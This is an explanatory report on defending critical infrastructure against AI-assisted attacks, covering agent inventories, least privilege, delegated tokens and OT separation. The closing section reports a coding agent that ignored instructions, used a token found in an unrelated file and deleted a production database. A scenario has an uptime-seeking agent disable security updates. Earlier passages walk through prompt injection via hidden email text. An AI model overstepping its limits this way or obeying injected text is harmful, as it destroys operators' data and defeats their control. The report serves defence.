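# Protecting critical infrastructure from AI-assisted cyber attacks: agent permissions, action logs and software package tracking

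## What AI changes in attacks on critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health, the economy or government, such as the power grid, water works, hospitals, railways and the offices that pay pensions. Operators of these systems usually have office computers for email, billing and staff records, as well as operational technology (OT). OT consists of the computers and controllers that monitor or run physical equipment such as pumps and breakers. An intruder in the office network can steal data and delay billing, but one who reaches the OT may be able to cut off the water.

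Much of this equipment is old. In its review of the year to August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) singled out sectors such as energy, where operators still run systems that were never meant to be connected to the internet, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

Attackers use AI to break into critical infrastructure, and operators have begun to give AI agents some of their own work. Three measures reduce the exposure: limiting what each agent can reach, recording what it does, and tracking vulnerable or malicious software packages.

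### How an AI agent completes a task

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with little or no human input between steps. The language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, takes in text and produces text. The software around it turns some of this output into requests to other programs, for example to read a file, query a database or send an email. Each request is called a tool call.

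Suppose a maintenance planner at a water utility tells an AI agent, "Pump 7 is leaking, please get it fixed this week." The agent looks up the pump in the maintenance database and finds the part number of its seal. It checks the stores system and finds no seal in stock. It opens the latest email from the supplier, who promises delivery on Wednesday. Then it creates a work order for Thursday and emails the repair crew. The agent has made five tool calls in response to one request, and the planner did not approve any of them separately.

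To do this, the agent needed access to three systems (the database, the stores system and a mailbox) and permission to change or send something in two of them. Most problems with agents start from this kind of access.

### Outside attackers and an operator's own agents

Outside attackers who use AI threaten every operator, including those that have never bought an AI product. An operator's own AI agents are a separate risk, and they can do harm even when nobody has broken in. Someone may manipulate an agent, or the agent may have too much access or make a mistake.

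Attackers mostly manipulate agents through prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads so that it follows their instructions. For example, the supplier's email to the invented utility could contain an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to forward the site's network drawings to an outside address. The planner would not see it, but the agent might act on it, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and no method yet separates the two with full reliability.

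Agents usually get too much access because it is convenient. If the utility's IT staff let the agent use the maintenance manager's account, and that account can also change pump settings, then so can the agent, although it never needs to do so to book a repair. The agent might also make a mistake, such as confusing pump 7 with pump 17 and booking the wrong one for a shutdown. Excess access does no damage by itself, but it determines how much damage an injected instruction or a mistake can do, so it deserves attention before either of them.

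The standard remedy is least privilege, the rule that an account or program gets only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. This also limits what outside attackers can reach, because an intruder who obtains an agent's credential (a password, key or token that proves an identity or carries permissions) gets the same access as the agent. The table shows how each of the three measures applies to both risks.

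| Measure | Against outsiders who attack with AI | Against failures of the operator's own agents |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting what each agent can reach | Reduces what an intruder gains from a hijacked agent or a stolen credential | Removes excess access and caps the damage from manipulation and mistakes |
| Recording what each agent does | Helps staff notice and trace an intruder who works through an agent | Lets staff find the tool call that went wrong; prevents nothing by itself |
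| Tracking software packages | Helps staff close known holes and catch malicious packages | Helps keep tampered components out of the agent; does nothing about an honest mistake |

No measure in the table stops an outsider from using AI. An operator can only change what the outsider finds on arrival.

### What the agencies reported in November 2026

The main US warning came from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and infrastructure. Its alert of 30 November, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), concerns attack software in which language-model agents automate stages of an intrusion. CISA says it has observed and responded to "numerous incidents" involving such software in the United States, at federal civilian agencies, state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and critical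 infrastructure organisations.

US agencies in autumn 2026 write "super intelligence (SI)" where others write "AI". They apply the term to agents that run on language models anyone can rent or download, so it does not mean a new level of machine ability.

CISA's main finding is that the frameworks let attackers work faster, target more organisations and try more ways into each, while using the same techniques against the same vulnerabilities as before. If that is right, the old defences still work and matter more. The defences CISA lists are familiar: fewer systems on the internet, prompt security updates, phishing-resistant logins, least privilege, segmented networks, central logs and a rehearsed incident response.

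British evidence points the same way. The NCSC handled 337 incidents that needed its support in the year to August 2026, and it saw no AI use in real attacks that enabled a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*. But that year ended just as the best known of the frameworks came into criminal use, so the year's data are limited evidence about them. In its advice of 24 November, the NCSC argued that the frameworks exploit easy targets such as default or leaked passwords and misconfigured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

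People also use AI to find flaws that nobody knew about, which makes the reassuring half of CISA's finding less comforting. European governments took websites offline in October after researchers used AI to uncover long-hidden vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that much of the web runs on, according to Reuters' *Canada detects AI-enabled cyber intrusion, may take public websites offline*. This does not contradict CISA, because an attack through an unknown flaw need not involve a new technique. But operators cannot install an update that does not exist yet, and until it does, they have to rely on limits on what an intruder can reach from the flawed system.

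CISA's alert does not say how many incidents occurred, name the victims or estimate losses. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that a CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. "Numerous" could therefore mean twenty attacks or several hundred. Outsiders cannot tell from the alert how an operator's chance of attack has changed, how many incidents did real damage, or whether any intruder reached OT.

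In September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned that attackers were using AI to find and attack industrial control systems exposed to the internet, according to its *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026). The campaign affected energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, critical manufacturing and commercial facilities. The centre says people still choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the operation, so attacks are not yet fully autonomous, but machines now do more of the other work.

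The most direct official source on the speed of these attacks is the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a notice dated 13 November. It reports that some intrusions using ARTEX went from initial targeting to privileged access, meaning administrator-level control, in under three hours. ARTEX is an open-source program whose developer said he meant it for authorised security testing, in which a specialist attacks a system with the owner's permission. Criminals and state-linked groups have used it since at least August 2026 against organisations in many sectors, including energy, healthcare and government. According to the FBI, ARTEX's activity is conspicuous enough to set off alerts, but its speed leaves defenders little time to coordinate a response.

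The FBI applies the three-hour figure only to "some intrusions". It gives no average and no count of the attacks that moved this fast, and it footnotes the figure to another source. Three hours is best read as a pace that a defence should be able to withstand, not as the speed of a typical attack. Small operators may still struggle to respond in that time. An intruder who starts at midnight could hold administrator rights before three in the morning. Louis Eichenbaum of the security vendor ColorTokens points out that a rural hospital or water utility may have nobody watching alerts at that hour (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). Even when someone is watching, the response may be too slow. Florian Roth, head of research at Nextron Systems, observes in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision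 to take a production system offline can still take an hour.

Roth also argues that scale should worry operators who think they are too small to attract attackers. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else faced only crude automated scanning. Computing time is cheap by comparison, so an attacker with agents can search an organisation's forgotten web pages and old interfaces, which no human specialist would have bothered with. Roth offers no measurements to support this argument, but it fits the FBI's observation that ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals, legacy services and links to third parties.

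The FBI says a compromise of customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a backup service, "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", a tenant being one customer's separate area in a shared cloud service. According to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, Microsoft says the attackers tried to access that many tenants, while the security company Huntress identified at least 162 as compromised. The 2,250 figure is therefore the wrong one to quote for successful break-ins, though the true total may be well above 162.

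### Five ways an organisation's own agents create risk

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the fullest official treatment of the other risk, an operator's own agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK, and they released it in May. It sorts the risks into five categories and illustrates each with a scenario. The scenarios are invented and none takes place in a control room, so they show how harm could occur but not how often it does.

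Privilege risks arise when an agent can do more than its job needs. In the agencies' scenario, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when the agent goes live. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent relies on and gains all of the agent's permissions, including those to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action is recorded under the trusted agent's name.

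The agencies' design and configuration category covers mistakes that people make when they put the system together. In one example, an agent handles customer support requests, and the organisation has added a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing it. The system checks permissions only at start-up and then relies on the stored result. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps making account changes that should each have required a new check. Because nothing separates this agent from the ones that handle billing and refunds, the attacker then moves on to those.

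Behaviour risks concern what an agent does within its permissions. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require a reboot. This would meet the goal but leave the system open to attack. Infrastructure operators have particular reason to consider this risk, because they often ask for uptime. The agencies also place prompt injection in this category, so it covers manipulated agents as well as mistaken ones.

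Structural risks come from connections among agents, tools and outside services. A small flaw in how agents coordinate can make them replan repeatedly and pass vague subtasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which agents further along accept as true. The system as a whole gives wrong answers or stops, even though no single component has failed badly.

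When several AI agents share a task, it can be hard to establish accountability after an error. Suppose that one agent plans a payment approval, another retrieves the records and a third executes the payment, and the wrong payment goes out. If each agent keeps only a partial log, staff may be unable to tell which agent or design choice caused the error, so they cannot be sure they have fixed it.

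The categories overlap, as the purchasing agent's misleading logs suggest, so they are more useful for testing the three measures than for classifying incidents. Tighter permissions directly reduce the privilege and design risks. Good action logs address most of the accountability problem. Package tracking helps with design and structural risks wherever an agent depends on components from elsewhere. Behaviour risks are the hardest to address, because permissions cannot stop an agent from choosing badly among the actions it is allowed to take. This partly explains why ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

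### Which documents bind whom

Nearly all of this is advice, which operators can disregard without breaking a rule. CISA "urges" organisations to act on its alert, the FBI "encourages" them to adopt the mitigations in its notice, and the six agencies "recommend" the practices in their guidance. The Canadian advisory and the NCSC's November advice are also voluntary.

The exception is Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which covers the order in which to install security updates. CISA refers readers of its alert to this directive. US law makes such directives compulsory for federal civilian agencies. They do not bind state or city governments, private power companies or municipal water utilities, though any of these may use the directive's method. An operator may still have other binding duties. Large US electricity companies, for example, must meet cyber security standards for the power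 grid.

Voluntary advice can also put some pressure on operators to act once they have received it. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, told Zurier that some organisations may be uncomfortable with the warnings because recipients may later have to answer for what they did about them.

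## Listing agents and exposed systems, and deciding what to allow

To follow the agencies' advice, an operator needs a list of the systems that outsiders can reach over the internet and a list of the AI agents running inside the organisation. Both lists are hard to complete because purchase records rarely include forgotten systems or agents that staff set up on their own.

The worked example from here on is an invented water utility that supplies 200,000 people from two treatment works and 60 pumping stations. It has four IT staff, and nobody watches security alerts at night.

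### Finding and removing internet-facing systems

To list exposed systems, staff start with the domain names, network addresses and cloud accounts the organisation owns, and scan them from outside as an attacker would. Public records of website certificates often turn up forgotten addresses. Staff should also ask contractors, who sometimes fit a mobile modem at a remote site so they can service equipment without driving there. For each system, the list should give its owner, its users and what an intruder could reach from it.

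Suppose the invented utility finds four such systems: its customer portal, the gateway staff use to log in from home, a supplier portal that the purchasing team abandoned two years ago, and a contractor's modem at a pumping station. Only the modem connects directly to OT, but it doesn't appear in any purchase record.

Florian Roth of Nextron Systems would remove many such systems, not just secure them, an approach he calls "defensive minimalism", according to Help Net Security. The organisation must justify every open port, plug-in, long-lived credential and supplier connection it keeps, and it withdraws some services entirely. Roth favours this because he thinks obscurity no longer protects anyone, since attackers' agents can read even the change history of code and archived copies of a website. A withdrawn service also needs no updates or alerts. He adds that organisations still need basics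 such as phishing-resistant logins, faster updates and offline backups. Removing a system also does not undo earlier exposure, because a password left in old code works until someone changes it.

Help Net Security's account of the proposal includes no estimate of the disruption it would cause, which would vary widely between services. The invented utility loses nothing by closing the supplier portal. If it closed the customer portal, people would have to report leaks by phone, and the lines would be busiest when a main had burst. Without the modem, a contractor would have to drive to the pumping station for every fault, and at night the delay could interrupt supply. Staff who lose a useful service may also replace it with an unofficial one that nobody has listed.

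Roth's case is strongest for services with few or no users. If people need a service in an emergency, moving it behind a secure login gives much of the benefit of closing it, with less disruption. So the utility closes the supplier portal, puts the modem's connection behind the staff gateway and keeps the customer portal. Before closing anything for good, staff can switch it off for a week, with notice, and see who complains. This trial can miss services that people use only once a year, such as a form for annual reports to a regulator, so staff should also check a full year of access logs.

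### Finding every agent

The IT department builds or buys some agents. Suppliers add others through routine updates to software the operator already uses, such as the email service or maintenance database. Staff start the rest, for instance by connecting a meeting assistant to their work calendar. Some agents create further agents for parts of a task, so one entry in the list may stand for several.

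A system should be listed as an agent if a language model in it chooses tool calls. A chatbot that only answers questions does not qualify, but staff should monitor it because an update could give it tools. A model that predicts when a pump's bearings will wear out is not an agent either, but it should still be listed if it is used in OT. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which eight partner agencies co-signed, advises operators to list every AI component in OT and anything that relies on it.

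For purchased software, the operator has to question the supplier, preferably before signing the contract. The operator needs to know where the model runs, whether the product works without a constant internet connection, whether the supplier trains its models on the operator's data, and whether the AI features can be switched off. CISA and its partners recommend settling these points, and they want suppliers to tell customers about signs that the AI can give improper advice. The supplier's answers affect both lists, because some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to function, which could expose a controller that was previously offline.

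Staff are more likely to declare their own agents if they do not expect punishment. A month in which anyone can report an agent without blame takes little effort to run.

### What to record, and how to decide

Each entry needs a named owner. Ben Beath, chief AI officer at the Microsoft services company Avanade, does not let an agent go live without a clearly identified person to contact if it breaks, according to IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*. He says people in his position often get no real answer when they ask who that is.

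Each agent's entry also names the model and who runs it, since an agent's behaviour can change when a supplier swaps the model. It lists the data the agent can see and the tools it can use, noting whether each tool can read, change, delete or send something. Staff should copy each credential's permissions from the system that enforces them, because a supplier's description may be out of date.

The last field, outside text, is the easiest to get wrong. It covers any text that someone outside the organisation could have written. For example, a work order looks internal, but if it began as a leak report on the customer portal, a stranger wrote part of it and could have hidden an instruction there.

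Staff then trace the worst outcome by assuming that the agent makes the most harmful tool calls its credentials allow, and following the effects through every person, system or other agent that acts on the result. An agent's purpose is a poor guide to the harm it could do. In a scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the update and deletes the logs, although the insider is not on the team allowed to delete them.

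For systems with many connected parts, the same agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety-engineering method that works back from unacceptable losses to the actions that could cause them. A small operator can start the same way. The invented utility would list losses such as dry taps, unsafe water and stolen customer data, then ask how each agent could contribute to them.

ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to rate agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is the hardest to estimate, so organisations can instead check whether the agent reads outside text. Reversibility is easy to overlook when the task seems trivial. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's request. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not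 reverse it.

Staff allow the agent if the worst outcome is tolerable and they can undo it. Otherwise they look for a restriction that would make it tolerable, such as removing a tool or requiring a person's approval. They refuse the agent if no restriction is enough, or if ordinary software would do the job. Sometimes it is better to drop the task, which the agencies suggest considering for low-value processes. A restriction takes effect only when someone has changed the permissions and tried the forbidden action to confirm that it fails.

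### The invented utility's three agents

The utility runs three agents, which together make 48,000 tool calls a day. The table shows what staff found when they first listed the agents, and what they decided.

| Field | Maintenance agent | Coding agent | Email agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls a day | 30,000 | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| Owner | Maintenance manager | Head of IT | Customer service manager |
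| Model | Rented; the maintenance software's supplier runs it | Rented; the utility pays for it directly | Part of the purchased email service |
| Tools | Search work orders and sensor history; create work orders | Edit and test code; install packages; publish to the customer portal | Read mail; look up customers; send replies |
| Data | Work orders; a copy of sensor readings | Scripts, portal code and the portal's database | Incoming mail; customer names, addresses and bills |
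| Credentials | The maintenance manager's own account | A key with no expiry date | An account shared by the customer service team |
| Outside text | Customers' leak reports inside work orders | Web pages and package documentation | Every incoming message and attachment |
| Worst outcome | Changes pump settings through the manager's account | Publishes a portal page that steals payment details | Sends customer records to a stranger |
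| Decision | Allow searches and draft work orders; refuse pump settings | Restrict: a developer approves whatever goes live | Restrict: it drafts replies and staff send them |

The number of tool calls an agent makes is a poor measure of its risk. The email agent makes only an eighth of the tool calls, but outsiders write nearly everything it reads, and it can send messages back to them. It therefore needs tighter limits than the maintenance agent, which mostly runs searches.

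A rule against changing pump settings can't be enforced on the maintenance agent while it uses the manager's account. The agent has to be moved off that account, so the next step after the inventory is to give each agent its own identity and permissions.

The utility's staff have to decide which kinds of action need approval, because approving every tool call would take too much time. At ten seconds each, 48,000 calls a day would take about 133 hours to approve, or the full working day of 17 people. Staff must make this decision themselves, because an agent that chooses when to ask for permission can also choose not to ask.

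### Why OT needs separate rules

An agent's wrong command in OT can overflow a tank or send badly treated water to homes. Staff can often recover from an agent's mistake in office systems by restoring data from a backup, but a backup cannot reverse these physical effects. Staff also cannot simply switch off suspicious equipment, because the interruption may cause the harm they want to prevent.

An added difficulty is that many OT sites rely on older equipment that lacks standard data formats and computing power, as CISA and its partners point out in their principles. Control systems may also need an answer within a strict time limit, which a language model in a distant data centre may miss.

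To describe where AI fits, the agencies use the Purdue model, a common way to divide an industrial site into levels, from sensors and valves at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Operators typically use predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from OT. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they can invent plausible but false answers.

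For other decisions, the principles distinguish between AI systems that give advice and those that control equipment. If a system only recommends a repair, engineers can review the recommendation through their usual process for approving changes. If it adjusts equipment directly, a problem can escalate before anyone notices, so the agencies advise operators to limit such control unless a person is involved. They also want operators to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation. Staff need to keep practising for this to work, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills.

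The principles favour designs in which OT pushes data out, so the AI system never has a standing connection into OT. The invented utility copies pump readings one way to the office network, where the maintenance agent searches the copy. An intruder who hijacks the agent still cannot reach a pump through it. The copy also needs protection, because readings and network diagrams can help an attacker plan.

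CISA and its partners illustrate the decision with a fictional operator considering AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before buying anything, the operator sets targets, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. It also sets limits, including that data collection may not push network use above 80% of capacity and that false alarms must be rare. Setting the numbers first makes it harder to declare a disappointing system a success. The only risk identified in the example is that staff replace equipment too early. A real assessment should also cover what happens when the system misses a failure, especially if engineers have stopped making their own inspections.

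### NIST's planned checklists for agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. It is preparing overlays that adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of AI system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay selects the relevant controls, modifies them where necessary, adds guidance and fills in values that the catalogue leaves open. For example, the catalogue includes a control for keeping an inventory of system components, but organisations choose how often to update it. An overlay for agents could set that interval and specify that agents count as components.

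NIST plans to cover both single agents and groups of agents that work together. Digital Health Insights reports that NIST's examples of single agents include coding assistants and office assistants that act on their own within a company's systems. All three of the invented utility's agents would start as single agents. If the email agent began passing leak reports directly to the maintenance agent, the two would become a multi-agent system, and an instruction hidden in an email could reach the maintenance agent. An operator can prepare for this distinction now by recording which other agents each agent sends work to or receives work from.

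No overlay for agents exists yet. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) outlines a series of five reports, with the agent overlay last. NIST intended to publish drafts of the first two by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was last updated on 20 October, and its only overlay text is an annotated outline for predictive AI from January.

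Operators should take inventory now rather than wait for the overlays. The overlays will be written for organisations that already have basic security controls in place, and those organisations will be free to choose which suggestions to adopt. In the meantime, operators can use the existing catalogue and the ten principles for agent identity that NIST released on 27 October, which are summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026).

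### How far to go beyond low-risk tasks

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) still advised using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks after its September revision, just as it had in May. A strict reading would rule out all three of the invented utility's agents, because the email agent handles personal details, the coding agent can change a page where customers pay, and the third agent works with sensor history that reveals how the water network runs.

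The guidance is not entirely consistent on this point. ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend giving agents more access and autonomy in phases, and describe how people should approve high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took such actions. MeriTalk's *CISA Offers Guide for Careful Agentic AI Adoption* presents the advice as a starting point, from which organisations can expand to more critical uses as they learn how the systems behave. That interpretation seems more workable, though it is weaker than what the agencies wrote.

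Operators have serious reasons to let agents do more, and the best is speed. Help Net Security reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts approval chains that still require human sign-off among the hardest gaps in defence. The alliance's draft briefing draws partly on a private meeting with more than 800 security chiefs, some of whose organisations had already suffered attacks of this kind. If an intruder can gain administrator rights in under three hours and the invented utility has no night shift, an agent that isolates an infected laptop at 2 a.m. may be safer than waiting for someone to wake up. Another reason is that an agent limited to trivial work may not be worth the effort of controlling it.

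But these reasons are much weaker for changing the chlorine dose at a treatment works than for isolating a laptop. Isolating a laptop is urgent, and staff can reconnect it in the morning if the agent was wrong. Conventional controllers already adjust chlorine quickly, and a mistake could make people ill. The Alliance's argument is about responding to attackers, so it doesn't support letting an agent run the plant.

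Andrew Tannenbaum, a cyber security lawyer at A&O Shearman, told IT Brew that organisations should start with lower-risk uses, watch how the controls work and add human oversight as the risk rises. The invented utility might let its email agent send standard acknowledgements after three months in which staff hardly changed its drafts. Those three months would show that the agent copes with ordinary mail, but they would provide very little evidence that it resists prompt injection, since perhaps nobody tried it. The utility should therefore let the agent do only things whose worst outcome it could tolerate, however good the agent's record looks. On that basis, it could allow acknowledgements with fixed wording but not replies containing customer data.

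### Finding the agents missing from the list

An incomplete inventory often looks tidy, but some signs suggest that agents or details are missing. If every agent listed came from the IT department, staff have probably not declared their own. If the outside-text field is "none" in most rows, whoever filled it in may have thought only of email. Undeclared agents may also show up as charges from a model provider that don't match the listed agents' usage, or as activity at 3 a.m. under the account of someone who works days.

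To find what is missing from the inventory, staff compare it with records that the agents do not write themselves. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (TechRadar), an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, identifies the most useful records as the permissions users have granted to outside applications, the accounts that belong to programs, and the tokens programs use to reach other services. Mitiga has a commercial interest in security monitoring, but the reasoning is sound because an agent needs some form of access to act, and the system that grants the access usually keeps a record of it.

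Suppose the example utility's login system shows five applications with agent-like access, but its inventory lists only three. One of the other two is a meeting assistant that an engineer connected to her calendar and mailbox. The other is a test copy of the coding agent whose key still works months after the test ended. Staff disallow the meeting assistant, revoke the test copy's key and record both decisions.

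This comparison will miss an agent that works through an employee's own account, because the login system records only the employee. Staff can look for such agents by comparing request counts. The three listed agents make about 48,000 tool calls a day, so if the databases, mail service and code store together record 55,000 automated requests, about 7,000 are unexplained, though some may come from ordinary scripts. Network logs can narrow the search by showing which computers contact AI providers.

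A manager can test the check by asking a colleague to set up a harmless agent without telling the people who keep the inventory. If they have not found it within a week, the check needs work. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend repeating the comparison periodically and denying access to any agent that is not on the register. Denying access is a sensible default in the office, but in OT staff should first find out what an unlisted connection does, because a supplier's undeclared AI feature may already be helping to control a pump.

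## Giving each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions

At the invented utility, the maintenance agent still uses the manager's account, and the email agent shares one with the customer service team. While agents share accounts with people, the utility cannot give an agent less access than those people have. Each agent therefore needs an agent identity, meaning an account that no person or other agent uses.

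### Three ways to give an agent access

Letting an agent use an employee's account is easy, but the agent can then do anything the employee can, and the logs record its tool calls under the employee's name. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said in October that he would not want to give an agent his own privileges or roles, according to MeriTalk (2026).

A shared service account belongs to several programs rather than to a person. It keeps the agent out of employees' accounts, but it must have every permission that any of the programs needs, and the logs do not show which program made a call. *Access groups*, a documentation page from the cloud hosting company Railway, describes a similar weakness. A Railway workspace token identifies a customer's workspace rather than a person, so it opens every project there, even if the customer has restricted which staff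 can see which projects.

The agent can also have its own identity and receive authority for one task at a time from the person who requests it. This is called delegation. It takes the most work to set up, but it is the only option that lets the logs show both who requested the task and which agent acted.

| | Employee's account | Shared service account | Own identity with delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|
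| What the agent can reach | Everything the employee can | Everything any program on the account needs | What the task needs and the user may do |
| Name in the logs | The employee | The account | The agent and the user |
| Effect of disabling the account | The employee is locked out too | Other programs stop | Only the agent stops |

Delegation requires a login server that can issue delegated authority and services that can check it, and older software may not support either. If it doesn't, the next best arrangement is a separate account for each agent, with a few fixed permissions. The utility would use such an account for the email agent even if delegation were available, because that agent responds to messages from customers and there is no employee whose authority it could use.

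### One request, from sign-in to permission check

Suppose the maintenance planner asks the maintenance agent to get pump 7 repaired, and the agent needs to create a draft work order. With delegation, the request goes through five steps.

1. The planner signs in to the utility's login server, which gives the agent's software a token that identifies her.
2. The agent proves its own identity to the same server with a certificate that it received when it started.
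3. The agent's software presents both proofs and asks for permission to create draft work orders in the maintenance database. The server checks that the planner may do this and that the agent may do it for her.
4. The server returns a new token that expires after five minutes. It contains the planner's name, the agent's name, the one service that should accept it and the one action it permits.
5. The agent attaches the token to its tool call. The maintenance database checks the server's signature and everything in the token, then creates the draft and logs both names.

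The planner can sign in with OpenID Connect, a common standard for proving who someone is. It builds on OAuth, a standard for issuing tokens that let one program use another. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list both among the standards that NIST may apply to agents. They note that OAuth is already the main authorisation method in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources.

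The swap in steps 3 and 4 is called OAuth token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force standardised in 2020 as RFC 8693. The standard allows two kinds of token. A delegation token names the user and, in a separate field, the agent acting for her. An impersonation token names only the user, so the database cannot tell the agent from the planner. Operators should ask suppliers for delegation, because impersonation has the same main problem as using the employee's account, except that the token expires. They should also check that the server is set to issue narrower tokens, since the standard allows this but does not require it.

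The certificate in step 2 can come from a system that follows SPIFFE, a standard for giving identities to running programs. Without something like it, an agent usually proves its identity with a key stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file can pose as the agent. Under SPIFFE, separate software on the machine checks that the running program is the expected one and issues a short-lived certificate that renews automatically. The certificate does not show whether the agent is behaving well, so a hijacked agent receives the same one. A four-person IT team may find such a system too much work to run, but the large cloud providers offer similar identities for programs they host.

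Someone who steals a copy of the planner's token can use it for only one kind of action in one database, for five minutes at most. But an attacker who controls the agent itself can keep requesting new tokens while the planner stays signed in, so staff also need a way to revoke the agent's access in an emergency.

If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the authority must not grow on the way. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, set out a rule for this. Let *a* be the permitted action, *r* the system or data it applies to, *b* the number of calls allowed, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of further hand-offs allowed. The second agent's token, marked with a prime, is valid only if

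*a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e* and *d′ < d*.

The second agent can therefore do no more than the first, and the chain has to end because *d* falls with each hand-off. MeriTalk reports that Felipe Fernandez of the security vendor Fortinet Federal recommends splitting work this way, with separate privileges for each agent. This limits what one hijacked agent can reach, but gives a small IT team more identities to manage.

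### When an agent uses its rights for the wrong person

Suppose a contractor's login gives him access only to the pumping station he services. He asks the maintenance agent, which still uses the manager's account, for the sensor history of all 60 stations. The database returns it because the request comes from the manager's account. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad permissions uses them for someone who lacks them. The insider in the scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners exploited the same weakness by having a patching agent delete firewall logs.

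With delegation, the token identifies the contractor, so the database rejects the request for the other 59 histories, which he has no right to access. In general, the agent can do only what the task requires and what both the user's permissions and its own allow.

Delegation protects much less against prompt injection. If the manager asks for a summary of leak reports and one report contains a hidden instruction, the token still correctly names the manager, who is authorized to access the data. The database has no way to detect that the next tool call came from an outsider's instruction. Narrow token permissions limit the damage, so the utility still has to work out what each task needs.

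The problem is worst for the email agent because the people who write to it have no accounts. Someone might ask for the latest bill for a neighbour's address, and the agent could find it because it can look up every customer. The utility can change the lookup tool so that it accepts only a case number and returns only the record that the mail system has matched to the sender. A forged sender address would still get through, which is one reason staff send the replies instead of the agent.

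### How a token for web domains deleted a database

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database that the company's customers rely on, with a single request that took nine seconds. The founder describes the incident in a post written the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

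The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. To do this, it looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know that it could also delete volumes.

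Crane writes that the deletion happened on a Friday, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, which makes the date 24 April. The AI Incident Database gives the same date, but IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* puts the deletion in May.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so "every token is effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Railway says it offered several levels of access and that this token had the broadest, covering the customer's entire account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* supports his claim about access levels, since it describes project tokens that work in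 only one environment.

Crane seems to be right about operations, though. Railway's levels limit where a token works but not which operations it can perform, so a token created to change a domain can also delete a volume. Around August, dimau asked on Railway's forum for a read-only token for an agent (*Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*), and the accepted answer was that none exists. A token for the test environment would probably have saved the live database, but it could still have deleted the test data.

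The agent carried out the deletion even though its instructions told it not to run destructive commands. This is good evidence that written instructions do not restrict an agent the way permissions do. When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. The list is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of almost anything after the fact.

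Crane's newest usable backup was three months old, and his customers spent that Saturday without records of who had booked their cars. Railway later recovered the data, according to Abdelwahab, and now lets customers undo deletions within 48 hours, even those made by a program.

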